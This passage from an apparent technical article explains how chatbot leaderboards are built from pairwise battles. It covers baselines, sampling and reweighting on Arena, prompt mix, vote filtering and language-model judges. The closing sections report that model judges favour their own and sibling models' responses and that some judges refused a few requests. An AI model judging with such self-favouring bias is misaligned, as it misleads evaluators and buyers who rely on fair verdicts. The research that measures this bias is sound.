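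Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this directly, counting slight and clear wins as different results. Two models got different results on the same prompt 45% of the time with o3 as the baseline, and 61% of the time with o3-mini, the most informative baseline. Even with o3-mini, then, 39% of the comparisons did not help to separate two models. The researchers calculate that an evaluator needs 617 prompts on which the results differ to detect a 55% win rate. They use a one-sided test, which needs fewer votes than the two-sided one above. With o3 as the baseline, an evaluator would have to run 1,372 prompts to get those 617, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

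The baseline mattered about as much as the judge. Depending on the judge, switching from the best baseline to the worst lowered the correlation with Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31. Switching from the best judge to the worst, with all pairs compared, lowered it by 0.18. Even the all-pairs rankings had a correlation of only 0.33 to 0.51 with Arena's. A good baseline can reproduce a judge's ranking with fewer comparisons, but it can't correct the judge's errors.

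They advise against using a baseline when there are only two or three models, since comparing three models with each other takes no more work than comparing each with an outside model. If the models have a natural reference point, such as an existing method that a new one is meant to improve, that should be the baseline. To rank more models, they recommend a baseline of middling strength, tested first on a small sample. In their experiments, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines.

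Which model counts as "middling" depends on the models being compared, though. Z would be a reasonable baseline for the four example models, but a poor one for a group of flagships that all beat it easily. As models improve, the evaluator has to move to a stronger baseline, and win rates against the old baseline can't be compared with those against the new one.

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, raise the further problem that changing the baseline can change the order of the models when preferences are non-transitive (A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C). They use many opponents instead of a single baseline. For each model judge, they sampled about 25,000 battles among 55 models, so each model appeared about 900 times. Each pair met only about 17 times on average, but a model's rating can be calculated from all of its roughly 900 battles.

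### Random pairs and adaptive choice

The evaluator can pick two models at random for each battle. As the pool grows, the number of battles needed then grows more slowly than if every pair had to meet equally often, because a new model only needs enough battles in total rather than enough against each opponent. Telling W from X by their ratings would take about 19,000 battles for each, provided that their opponents were of similar strength and already had precise ratings. Comparing them directly would take 9,500 battles between the two. In a pool of 100 models, W would meet X once in 99 battles on average, so it would have to fight about 940,000 battles to reach that number.

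A model's average win rate against a randomly chosen opponent is called its *Borda score*. According to *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), simple methods based on this score can work even when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. But the score depends on which other models are in the pool. W's average against X, Z and Y is 57.5%. If Y's developer added three more models exactly as strong as Y, W's average would rise to 60.8% with no change in W. Fitting ratings avoids this problem as long as the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes well.

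Random drawing also ignores the results so far. It may add another vote to a pair that already has thousands while a new model has few. Adaptive designs use those results to choose the next pair.

In its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS gave each pair a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the uncertainty about its win rate:

probability ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here *n* is the number of votes the pair already has, and *v* is the estimated variance. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 10 votes and the other 100, the rule chooses the first about 30 times as often.

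LMSYS tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. Random drawing needed 54% more votes than the adaptive rule to estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision (6,800 versus 4,400), but only 5% more to estimate ratings (17,200 versus 16,400). The choice of pair matters less for ratings because each rating already pools evidence from all of a model's opponents. This rule therefore hardly seems worth using for a leaderboard of ratings.

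An adaptive rule can also aim to rank the leading models sooner, though this leaves weaker models with less precise ratings. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a paper on finding the best model for an individual user, describes such a rule. It first picks a model whose score is high or uncertain, then an opponent with a similar rating. According to the paper, this mirrors Chatbot Arena's practice.

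The votes in the 2024 paper were spread very unevenly across pairs of models. Among the dozen models whose results it showed, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 had met 3,053 times, while Gemini Pro and Llama 2 13B had met 30 times. LMSYS said that it concentrated votes on models of similar performance, but GPT-4 Turbo won 76% of its battles with Claude 2.1. The stated rule does not fully describe the data, because a platform's schedule also depends on when models arrive and which ones it wants to feature.

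### Arena's current sampling policy

Arena's current rules are closer to random drawing. Arena says a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The policy's 30 April 2026 version gave an example, "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". The undated version drops the example but still allows adjustments, so readers can't tell from the policy how often W would appear compared with Y.

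Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Up to 80% may therefore include an unreleased model that a developer is testing under an anonymous label. Someone comparing W with X might find only 200 battles between public models in a set of 1,000. Battles against unreleased models can still help to rate the public ones, but only to the extent that the votes also measure the unreleased models' strength. Critics have complained that open-weight models, such as Z, get fewer battles than closed ones.

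Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. With 1,000 decisive votes against well-measured opponents of equal strength, the margin of error would be about ±22 points, which is small enough to tell W from Y but not W from X.

Arena may also retire models from battles, for example when a model is no longer publicly available, when its series has a newer model, or when several developers offer cheaper models with strictly better overall scores. Retirement leaves more votes for current models, but it also means that many models on the list can never be paired with the newest ones.

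Since March 2026, Arena has also converted 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly sampled models. It began counting votes from these battles towards its leaderboards on 12 May.

### The limits of reweighting

Arena claims in its policy that because it reweights the votes, "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". LMSYS divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing its pair, as the 2024 paper describes. If the platform draws W and X ten times as often as Z and Y, each vote on Z and Y counts ten times as much as each vote on W and X, so the two pairs have equal influence. Survey researchers use the same technique to correct for groups they sampled too rarely.

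If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, uneven sampling would make some ratings less precise but would not bias them. Real preferences don't follow the model exactly, so the fitted ratings are a compromise between pairs that imply slightly different ratings. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that an unadjusted fit then gives more influence to the pairs compared most often. A platform could therefore change the ratings just by changing how often it compares each pair. Reweighting addresses this by estimating the ratings that fit best when all pairs count equally.

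But the claim can't be true for every set of probabilities, because a pair with no chance of being selected has no votes to reweight. LMSYS itself assumed that every pair's probability stays above some positive minimum when it derived its estimates of win rates. Retirement breaks this condition, since a model retired in 2025 cannot be paired with one added in 2026.

For example, suppose people actually prefer W to Y 75% of the time, while all the other win rates are as in the original table. If W and Y never meet, their battles with X and Z will still produce ratings of about 1500 and 1400, which predict a win rate of 64%. Only battles between W and Y would reveal this error, and no set of weights can correct it without them.

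Rare pairs cause a milder problem. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 13B met in 30 battles, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 met in 3,053. To give both pairs equal influence, each vote on the first pair has to count about 100 times as much as a vote on the second. But a win rate based on 30 votes has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points, so reweighting removes the bias towards popular pairs but adds noise from unpopular ones.

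Ratings based on fewer votes are still less certain, even with the reweighting that LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of its open-source ranking software, describes as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly. In the announcement's example, which uses one of the platform's public datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a margin of about ±6 points, while an earlier preview of it has a margin of ±16.

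Weighting by pair also does not correct for differences in prompts. If W was compared with X mostly in spring and with Z mostly in autumn, and users asked harder questions in autumn, the comparisons with Z would still involve harder questions on average, even if both pairs had equal weight.

These problems are probably small for models that are active at the same time, because each is compared with many of the others. They matter more for comparisons between old and new models, where the ratings rely heavily on the Bradley–Terry model to estimate results for the missing pairs.

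### Placing a new model among near equals

Inclusion Arena, a platform that collects votes inside consumer apps, pairs models with similar ratings on purpose. Users see responses from two or three anonymous models during an ordinary conversation and pick the best. The paper *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses 501,003 comparisons of 49 models, nearly all from an app for chatting with fictional characters.

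A new model begins with *placement matches*, a binary search for its place in the ranking. It first plays a set number of battles against the model in the middle of the ranking. If it wins, it moves on to the middle of the upper half, and if it loses, to the middle of the lower half. The search stops when the win rate is close to 50% or fewer than three models remain. Doubling the number of models adds one round, so a list of 427 needs no more than about nine rounds.

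Mistakes are common because the rounds are short. Wang and colleagues used ten battles per round in one of their tests. With ten battles, a newcomer that is 50 points better than its opponent has about a 22% chance of losing more battles than it wins, and it would then continue in the wrong half. The result is only a starting rating, which later battles can correct.

After placement, the platform uses *proximity sampling*, which allows battles only between models whose ratings differ by less than a set limit. Among these pairs, it favours those that have met less often. In a simulation of 100 models spread over 1,000 rating points, a limit of about 150 points recovered the true ratings best. A lower limit left the network of compared models poorly connected, and a higher one used votes on predictable battles. In a related simulation with 10,000 battles, proximity sampling reduced the total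 variance of the ratings by 37% compared with random pairing.

The gain is probably smaller for a list like Arena's. If 100 models are spread evenly over 1,000 points, two random models are on average 333 points apart, which gives the stronger one a win rate of 87%. Two thirds of the models on Arena's list fall within a 222-point range, so random pairs there are much more evenly matched.

A test on real votes showed a smaller benefit. Wang and colleagues replayed 1,093,875 decisive votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena and compared proximity sampling with the platform's own schedule. Proximity sampling did worse with narrow windows and matched the platform's schedule only when the window reached about 250 points and included more than 56% of the original battles. With a wide enough window, it reached an average error of about 3 points using 66% of the battles, about one eighth fewer than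 the 75% the platform's schedule needed. Requiring each model to have a minimum number of comparisons with the others made the results worse because it added less informative battles.

*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search with models as judges. The evaluator starts by comparing six models with each other, then inserts the others one at a time. It compares each new model with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the relevant half, and so on until the new model has a rough position. All the other models on the list act as judges. The evaluator then compares the new model with its neighbours, for example the two above and the two below, and repeats this step if the model moves.

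For *n* models and *k* questions, the number of comparisons in the search grows in proportion to k·n·log(n), instead of k·n² for every pair. On one set of questions, the full method used 521,495 judgments, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with Chatbot Arena's. Comparing every pair used about four times as many judgments (2,245,874) without improving the correlation (0.956). The search alone, without the comparison with neighbours, used 320,715 judgments and reached 0.952.

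Inserting models one by one could make the result depend on the order in which they are added. Yin and colleagues shuffled the order five times and found that the correlation hardly changed, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. This suggests that order has little effect on the list as a whole, but a high overall correlation can hide a few misplaced models. The search also assumes that a model that beats the one in the middle of the list would beat most of the lower half, which may not be true of a model with unusual strengths and weaknesses.

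Both systems rank models efficiently but are less suited to comparing models as different as W and Y. With a window of 80 points, W would meet X and Z but never Y after placement, so its 64% win rate against Y would be only a prediction. A buyer deciding whether W is worth ten times the price of Y needs that win rate, and an evaluator can check it by reserving some votes for pairs with widely separated ratings. Inclusion Arena has a few such votes by accident, because its early pairings were random and Wang and colleagues substituted Qwen2.5-Max whenever another model's API failed.

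## Choosing prompts and collecting human votes

A battle compares two models only on the task in its prompt. If every prompt is a request for film recommendations, W's win rate against Y measures how well W recommends films compared with Y. The win rate also depends on who votes, because a lawyer and a student may prefer different answers to the same question.

### Where the prompts come from

Visitors to Arena type whatever they like, so its win rates cover a wide range of uses. LMSYS sorted prompts from the platform's first nine months into about 600 topics, and the largest topic made up only 1% of them. But these prompts come from people who chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a similar platform run by the French government, warns that such visitors may write short, simple prompts to test the models instead of bringing real tasks.

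An evaluator can also select a fixed set of prompts. LMSYS (2024) took requests from its users, grouped them by topic and had a language model count how many of seven criteria each prompt met. It then scored each topic by the average count for its prompts. With a fixed set, every model answers the same prompts, but the win rate depends on what the evaluator considers a good prompt.

When a company collects prompts from its own users, the resulting win rate applies to those users. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a chat application for its contributors. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), most prompts in the application are conversational, while 12.4% are coding tasks and 4.0% are reasoning tasks.

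Experts ask different questions from everyone else. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) matched more than 580,000 prompts from Scale's application to the job titles on users' résumés. Healthcare workers were more likely to ask about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other users asked more about exercise and sleep. A classifier rated 61% of the healthcare workers' medical questions as highly difficult. A hospital choosing between W and Y would learn more from healthcare workers' questions than from the public's.

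A model's win rate can depend heavily on the topic of the prompts. LMSYS compared GPT-4 with the open-weight Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only 30 prompts per topic.

A change in the mix of prompts can therefore move ratings even if the models stay the same. Suppose W beats Y on 60% of everyday prompts and 72% of hard ones. If a third of the prompts are hard, W wins 64% overall, which matches its 100-point lead, and a larger share of hard prompts would widen that lead.

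| Share of hard prompts | W's win rate against Y | W's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70 |
| One third | 64% | 100 |
| Half | 66% | 115 |
| All | 72% | 164 |

On a live platform, the mix of prompts can change within days. In the late summer of 2025, Google's image model nano-banana brought a surge of visitors to Arena, and some asked for pictures in chats where the models could not produce any. Votes on those chats would mostly have compared how the models declined. Arena used a language model to find these requests and removed them from its leaderboard for models that read images. A few days later, it began filtering them from the text leaderboard too.

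### Hard and expert prompts

Arena publishes separate ratings for demanding prompts. The older category, "hard", dates from May 2024. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that Meta's Llama 3 70B checked over a million prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt's hardness score is the number of criteria it meets. The ratings still come from people's votes on the models' answers.

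The standard for a hard prompt is fairly loose, and about a third of all prompts meet it. In November 2025 Arena introduced Arena Expert, which keeps only 5.5% of prompts, chosen for their depth of reasoning and specificity. It also added eight leaderboards for occupational fields, including medicine, law and mathematics.

A stricter category can reveal differences that the full list hides, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, but it has fewer votes, so each rating is less precise. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so keeping a third of the votes makes a margin about 1.7 times as wide, and keeping 5.5% makes it about 4.3 times as wide. If W's overall rating had a margin of ±5 points, its expert rating would have a margin of about ±21. So the expert category is better at telling two models apart only if the gap between them is more than 4.3 times as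 large on expert prompts as on the full list.

Arena Expert selects prompts by their content, without checking who wrote them. Someone who pastes in a graduate exam question can cast an "expert" vote without being able to check the answer. The category also changes over time. In his talk on Arena's data, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) points out that users' prompts and expectations have changed since the platform's early days, so a model's results on expert prompts from different years come from different tests.

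### What the voter sees and chooses

Arena labels the two answers only "Model A" and "Model B". Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a famous developer, which matters especially when a flagship like W is compared with a small model like Y.

Shuffling the order of the answers, as Cohere does, cancels most of the effect of any preference for one side of the screen. If the left-hand answer gets an advantage worth 50 rating points, W would beat Y 70.3% of the time from the left and 57.1% from the right. The average is 63.7%, close to W's true win rate of 64.0%.

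The voter can choose A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". Arena added "both are bad" five days after launching. Unlike the other options, it requires voters to judge the answers against their own standard, as they would when marking out of ten, and that standard can change.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how voters' standards changed, using 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models with fixed versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

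The ranking was more stable. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, although it had fallen by up to 9 points during 2023, based on a small number of votes. The data contained no prompt text, so harder prompts could explain some of the increase in "both are bad" votes, but controlling for language, coding, mathematics and difficulty labels only reduced the increase from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. This stability is good evidence for relying on comparisons, at least when the aim is to rank models over a long period.

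Gostev reports the opposite trend. In battles between the top 25 models, "both are bad" votes fell from 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 9% in the latest period. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues followed fixed models, while Gostev's top 25 changed as better models arrived.

Users can continue the conversation with the same two models until they vote. Revealing the models' names after the vote satisfies users' curiosity, but it may help regular voters recognise each model's style, which would gradually weaken the models' anonymity.

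Early conversations on the platform averaged 1.3 turns, so the votes mostly reflected first answers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) required at least three turns, and the median conversation had six. Their project, HUMAINE, sent every message to both models, which makes the comparison fairer but less natural. If W asks a clarifying question and Y answers straight away, the user's reply to W also goes to Y.

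### Filtering the votes

Anonymity fails if a user asks the models who they are. LMSYS at first discarded conversations that contained names such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". In July 2025 Arena strengthened this filter with a language model that detects attempts to reveal a model's identity, such as "What is your name?" It labels less than 4% of votes as containing such attempts. The filter can't detect when a voter recognises a model from its tone.

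The same update strengthened a filter for repeated prompts. Arena counts how often each prompt appears and keeps only a limited number of samples of each prompt in the most frequent 0.5%. This removes about 10% of all votes. Without the filter, a riddle that thousands of visitors paste in could influence the ratings as much as thousands of different tasks.

Some people also vote without reading the answers. LMSYS's 2024 paper describes a test that compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pair:

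p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

Here *n* is the number of earlier votes on the pair, and *k* is the number of those that favoured the second model at least as much as the new vote does. If 9 of 99 earlier votes went to the second model, another vote for it has a *p* of 0.10. One such vote is weak evidence, so the test adds up −2·ln(p) over the user's votes and flags the user if the total exceeds a limit. Ten such votes would total 46, above the limit of about 35 for ten votes at the stricter of two settings that LMSYS tried.

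LMSYS tested the method on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 ordinary users. The stricter setting caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. The looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight. The method measures only how unusual the votes are, so it could also flag a specialist who correctly prefers answers that most people reject.

In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, though it did not describe its test. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently across all votes. The rankings hardly changed, so the earlier inconsistencies had probably done little harm, at least to the ratings of models with many votes.

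### Battles inside ordinary chats

Arena inserts battles between random models into some direct chats. It tells users on a help page that this may happen and that they will return to the chat after voting (Arena, 2026). Since May 2026, Arena's ratings have included votes from these battles. Arena also planned to add the votes it had collected between March and May, and warned that scores might shift slightly.

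The extra votes narrow the margins of error, and they probably come from people with more realistic tasks. Arena found that the prompts were longer and harder than in standard battles, with more coding and more detailed instructions. They also came with an earlier conversation. This change in the prompt mix could help models that are good at long technical exchanges, even if no model improved.

The choices differ too. Users can skip the vote, and Arena discards skipped battles, so users pick a winner in every remaining battle. In the 2023 and 2024 battles that Chen and colleagues studied, 36% of votes were ties or "both are bad".

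Arena found two biases in the new votes. Voters favoured the left-hand response, and they favoured models from the same developer as the earlier turns of the chat. To correct for this, it added two terms to the Bradley–Terry fit for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, called *is_direct_battle* and *same_org_indicator*. Arena did not publish the equation, but in rating points the natural form is

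lead of the left-hand model = R(left) − R(right) + a·D + b·[S(left) − S(right)]

*R* is a model's rating. *D* is 1 for a battle inside a direct chat and 0 otherwise. *S* is 1 if the model comes from the same developer as the earlier turns and 0 otherwise, so the last term is zero when both models come from that developer or neither does. The fit estimates *a* and *b* along with the ratings, so that these two terms, rather than the ratings, absorb the biases.

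The bias towards the left matters little if each model appears equally often on both sides. The same-developer bias is more serious because random sampling does not remove it. Users choose which models they talk to, so a developer's popular models will have written the earlier turns in more of the chats.

Suppose the same-developer advantage is worth 40 points and that, in battles between W and X inside direct chats, models from X's developer wrote the earlier turns 60% of the time, models from W's developer 10%, and other developers' models the rest. X would then gain 24 points on average and W would gain 4, so W's true lead of 10 points would look like a deficit of 10. If these battles supplied half of the votes between W and X, the two would appear equal. If Z's developer is little known, Z would hardly ever receive the advantage.

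Using a single value of *b* for the correction assumes that the advantage is equally large for every developer, although some developers' models may have a more recognisable style than others. The correction may also remove some genuine preference, since a user who chose W's developer probably likes how its models write. Removing it seems right for a general leaderboard, where a developer should not gain just because its fans use the site more. A team already using W and deciding whether to switch might learn more from the uncorrected results.

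### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI bases its SEAL Showdown ranking on comparisons that users make during ordinary chats. The voters are verified users of Scale AI's application, with one account each, and they can use a range of models for free for their own tasks.

The application occasionally offers a user a comparison, which the user can decline before seeing either answer. This reduces bias, because people who could skip after seeing the answers might avoid difficult choices. One answer comes from the model the user is already talking to, which Scale calls the *in-flow* model, and the other comes from an opponent. Arena instead draws both models at random, so neither needs to be the one the user chose.

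If Scale matched the model each user is chatting with against a random opponent, most battles would involve GPT-4.1, the application's most popular model. Scale therefore first draws a pool of pairs, using the formula from LMSYS's adaptive rule to favour pairs with few votes or uncertain results. It then waits until someone is chatting with one of the two models in a pair. Battles are therefore spread more evenly across models than usage is, but less evenly than the rule alone would spread them.

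Both answers appear at the same time without the models' names, and the user chooses "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad". The application then reveals the names and suggests switching to the winner. The conversation continues from the winning answer, or from the in-flow model's answer after a tie. Users have a reason to choose carefully because their vote affects the rest of their conversation.

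Scale's fit includes a term for any advantage the in-flow model has. This term covers only the exact model in the chat, while Arena's covers every model from the same developer. So if someone is chatting with an older version of W and the current W appears as the opponent, Scale's term does not adjust for any advantage the current W gains from resembling the older version.

The prompts also affect how models rank on Showdown. Scale found that Claude models with extended thinking beat their non-thinking versions on difficult prompts, but most prompts were easy or moderate, so thinking gave no consistent advantage overall. That overall result is of little use to a buyer with difficult technical work.

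### Who votes

In 2024, LMSYS expected its voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. In the data Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters, identified by network address, cast 22% of the votes. On Showdown, by contrast, users with fewer than 20 battles each supplied 95% of battles. But Showdown's users are not typical of the public either, since 89% have a college degree and their median age is 31.

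Petrova and colleagues recruited and paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, then weighted the results to match census data. They work at Prolific, which sells this kind of recruitment, so they have an interest in finding that recruitment matters. Across 28 models, rank within an age group differed from overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

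Some of this movement must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models scored too close together to rank reliably. But chance would also move ranks between political and ethnic groups of similar size, so the larger shifts between age groups are probably real.

Gu and colleagues analysed 108,176 battles and found that a statistical model also predicted votes significantly better when it included the voter's profession, even after they controlled for the topic of the prompt. With so many battles, even a small effect can be statistically significant. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. If W were better at coding in ways that only engineers notice, a leaderboard with few engineers among its voters would underrate it.

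### What voters can judge

People who write their own prompts can usually judge whether an answer is what they wanted. Someone who asks for an email to their landlord, for example, knows what tone suits the landlord and how long the email should be. People are less able to judge answers on subjects they don't know, such as a drug interaction, because they may miss an error that is stated confidently. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of French votes on Compar:IA, stresses that rankings based on such votes measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability.

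LMSYS compared its voters with two experts, graduate students at Berkeley who spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. Each battle was between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2 13B. Voters agreed with an expert on 73% to 83% of battles, while the experts agreed with each other on 79% of battles in one pairing and 90% in the other. LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality and that most of the gap came from voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

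Those agreement rates are high partly because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. If there were no ties, a voter and an expert who each picked at random, but chose GPT-4 Turbo as often as the real ones did, would still agree 67% to 75% of the time. Ties would lower that range. A test with more evenly matched models, such as W and X, would show more clearly how well voters can judge.

Voters picked the right winner overall, but their win rates showed a smaller gap between the models than the experts' did. Against Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the battles according to the voters, 87% according to one expert and 89% according to the other. By the usual formula, the voters' figure implies a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' figures imply 330 to 370. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the voters again gave GPT-4 Turbo fewer wins than either expert did.

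Random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. If a fifth of the votes between W and Y were coin tosses, W's win rate would fall from 64.0% to 61.2%, and its rating lead would shrink from 100 points to 79. The distortion is worse if voters consistently miss a type of error that one model makes more often, because the wrong model can then come out ahead even after a very large number of votes.

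## Using a language model as the judge

A language model can give thousands of verdicts in the time a person needs to read a few answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected about 60,000 judgments from five models for $157, roughly a quarter of a cent each. At that price, an evaluator can run every pair on every prompt and repeat this when a new model appears. But a model judge's preferences differ from people's, and the judge is usually made by a developer whose own models are in the comparison.

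### The procedure

The judge receives the user's prompt, both responses without the models' names, and an instruction. Han and Kim asked the judge which response "better serves the user's request". It had to justify its choice in at most three sentences and end with a line reading A, B or tie, so that a program could read the verdict.

Such a general question leaves the judge to decide how much accuracy matters compared with, say, brevity. Explicit criteria remove that choice. Kargi and Salinas had each judge score both responses from 1 to 10 on adherence, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency, and compared the averages. But averaging gives every criterion equal weight, which can produce odd results. A response that scores 9 on five criteria and 3 on factuality averages 8, the same as one that scores 8 on everything, so a polished letter to a landlord that cites a non-existent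 law could tie with a correct one.

The judge then reads the same two responses in the opposite order. If both verdicts name the same model, that model wins the battle. If the verdicts conflict, the usual rule is to record a tie. The five judges in Han and Kim's study were consistent in 79% to 89% of battles, but in *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that the verdicts of four older families of open-weight models reversed in 55.4% of pairs. The order itself must have decided many of those verdicts. A judge that chose by content, with some random noise, would pick a given response with some probability *p* each time, so its two verdicts would conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Newer commercial models seem less sensitive to order. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* measured a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, on tests where their bias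 towards certain styles ranged from 0.10 to 0.76.

Repeated runs show how much a verdict depends on chance. Han and Kim had language models judge 500 battles three times in both orders. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times in every battle, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did so in 81%. Repeatable verdicts can still be bad. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

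A judge sometimes fails to return a verdict. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of its 10,000 requests, and in a pilot run a 300-token limit cut some judges off before they finished. These numbers are small, but if refusals cluster on medical questions, for example, dropping them changes the mix of prompts. Like the models it compares, the judge is a specific configuration, so the evaluator should record its version and reasoning effort just as carefully.

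As a last step, Han and Kim compared the judges with human voters on 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles among nine models, all with a vote for one side. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement with the voters ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. This is very low, but a single vote is noisy, and errors on individual battles can cancel out in a ranking. They mostly did for Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, which each ordered only 2 of the 36 possible pairs of models differently from the voters. Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 differed on 6 pairs, and Luna on 15. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result.

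The larger Claude models therefore agreed less with the voters than the small one did. They may have been worse judges, or they may have noticed errors that the voters missed. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

Collecting more verdicts from a poorly chosen judge doesn't help much. On the 23 pairs where voters preferred one model by at least 60 to 40, Haiku reliably reproduced their choice on 22 with only 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed on 16 of the 23 at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. An evaluator who can collect a few hundred human votes should probably use them to choose the judge.

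### What swapping the order repairs

Suppose a model judge compares W with Y, and people prefer W's response in 64% of battles. In 30% of battles, chosen at random, the judge picks whichever response comes first. In the rest, it chooses as people would. If W always comes first, its win rate is 0.7 × 64% + 30%, or 74.8%. If W always comes second, its win rate is 44.8%, and Y appears to be the better model.

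Running both orders gives W a score of 59.8%. This removes the advantage of going first, but it also shrinks W's lead over Y from 100 rating points to 69, because 30% of the battles become ties regardless of how good the responses were.

Dropping the flipped battles would bring W back to 64.0%, but this is better than counting them as ties only if the judge flips at random. Order probably matters most when two responses are close. Suppose that people would split evenly on every flipped battle and that W wins 70% of the others. People still prefer W in 64% of all battles, which is the result of counting flips as ties, whereas dropping them gives 70%.

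| Which battles flip | W wins in both orders | Y wins in both orders | Verdict flips | W's win rate, flips as ties | W's win rate, flips dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 44.8% | 25.2% | 30% | 59.8% | 64.0% |
| Only toss-ups | 49% | 21% | 30% | 64.0% | 70.0% |

An evaluator cannot tell from the verdicts alone which row applies. They can report the share of flips and the win rate under both rules, or ask people to vote on a sample of the flipped battles.

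Swapping the order of the responses does not correct a judge's bias toward a response itself, rather than its position. Suppose W's developer also made the judge, and in 10% of battles the judge picks W over X regardless of quality. W's win rate against X is then 56.3% instead of 51.4%, whichever response comes first, and its lead grows from 10 points to 44. If the judge came from X's developer and were equally biased toward X, W would win 46.3% of battles and trail by 26 points. Response length also biases model judges, and swapping does not remove that bias either.

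### Self-preference and its rival explanations

In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* showed that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from that of other models and people. The paper also reported fine-tuning experiments in which the better a model recognised its own text, the stronger its self-preference.

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) reports that model judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. If people chose a model's responses in half of its battles, the model would choose them in 85%. Han and Kim write that twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 that already had a human vote. Most of the judges favoured the responses of sibling models as well as their own.

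The 70% figure alone does not show that judges favor text because it is their own. A model may choose its own response because that response is better, because the model cannot tell which is better, or because models in general tend to choose that kind of writing. Researchers have used several study designs to separate these explanations.

| What the researchers compare | What this helps to rule out | What could still mislead |
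|---|---|---|
| A judge's choices and people's votes on the same battles | The judge's response won because people liked it more | Model judges may share tastes that people lack |
| A judge's choices and the correct answers | The judge's response won because it was right | The judge may be guessing on questions it cannot solve |
| A judge's treatment of its own losing answer and of another model's | The judge was guessing | One losing answer may be better than the other |
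| Two responses with nearly equal scores | One response was clearly better | The scores may be biased too |
| Different judges' verdicts on the same responses | The response was better, or all judges like its style | The judges may differ in other ways |

Arena's design is the first of these. It allows fairly for quality as voters see it, since a model's choice of its own response doesn't count as bias if people also preferred that response. But the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters, and even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. If models favor W's style more than people do, W and every other judge will choose W's responses more often than people do. Part of the 70% could therefore come from a taste the judges share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) argues for this explanation in a different dataset,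 where it detects no extra preference for a model's own text. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) add in *Play Favorites* that when judges give scores, people and models may also use the scale differently, and that earlier studies wrongly ignored this.

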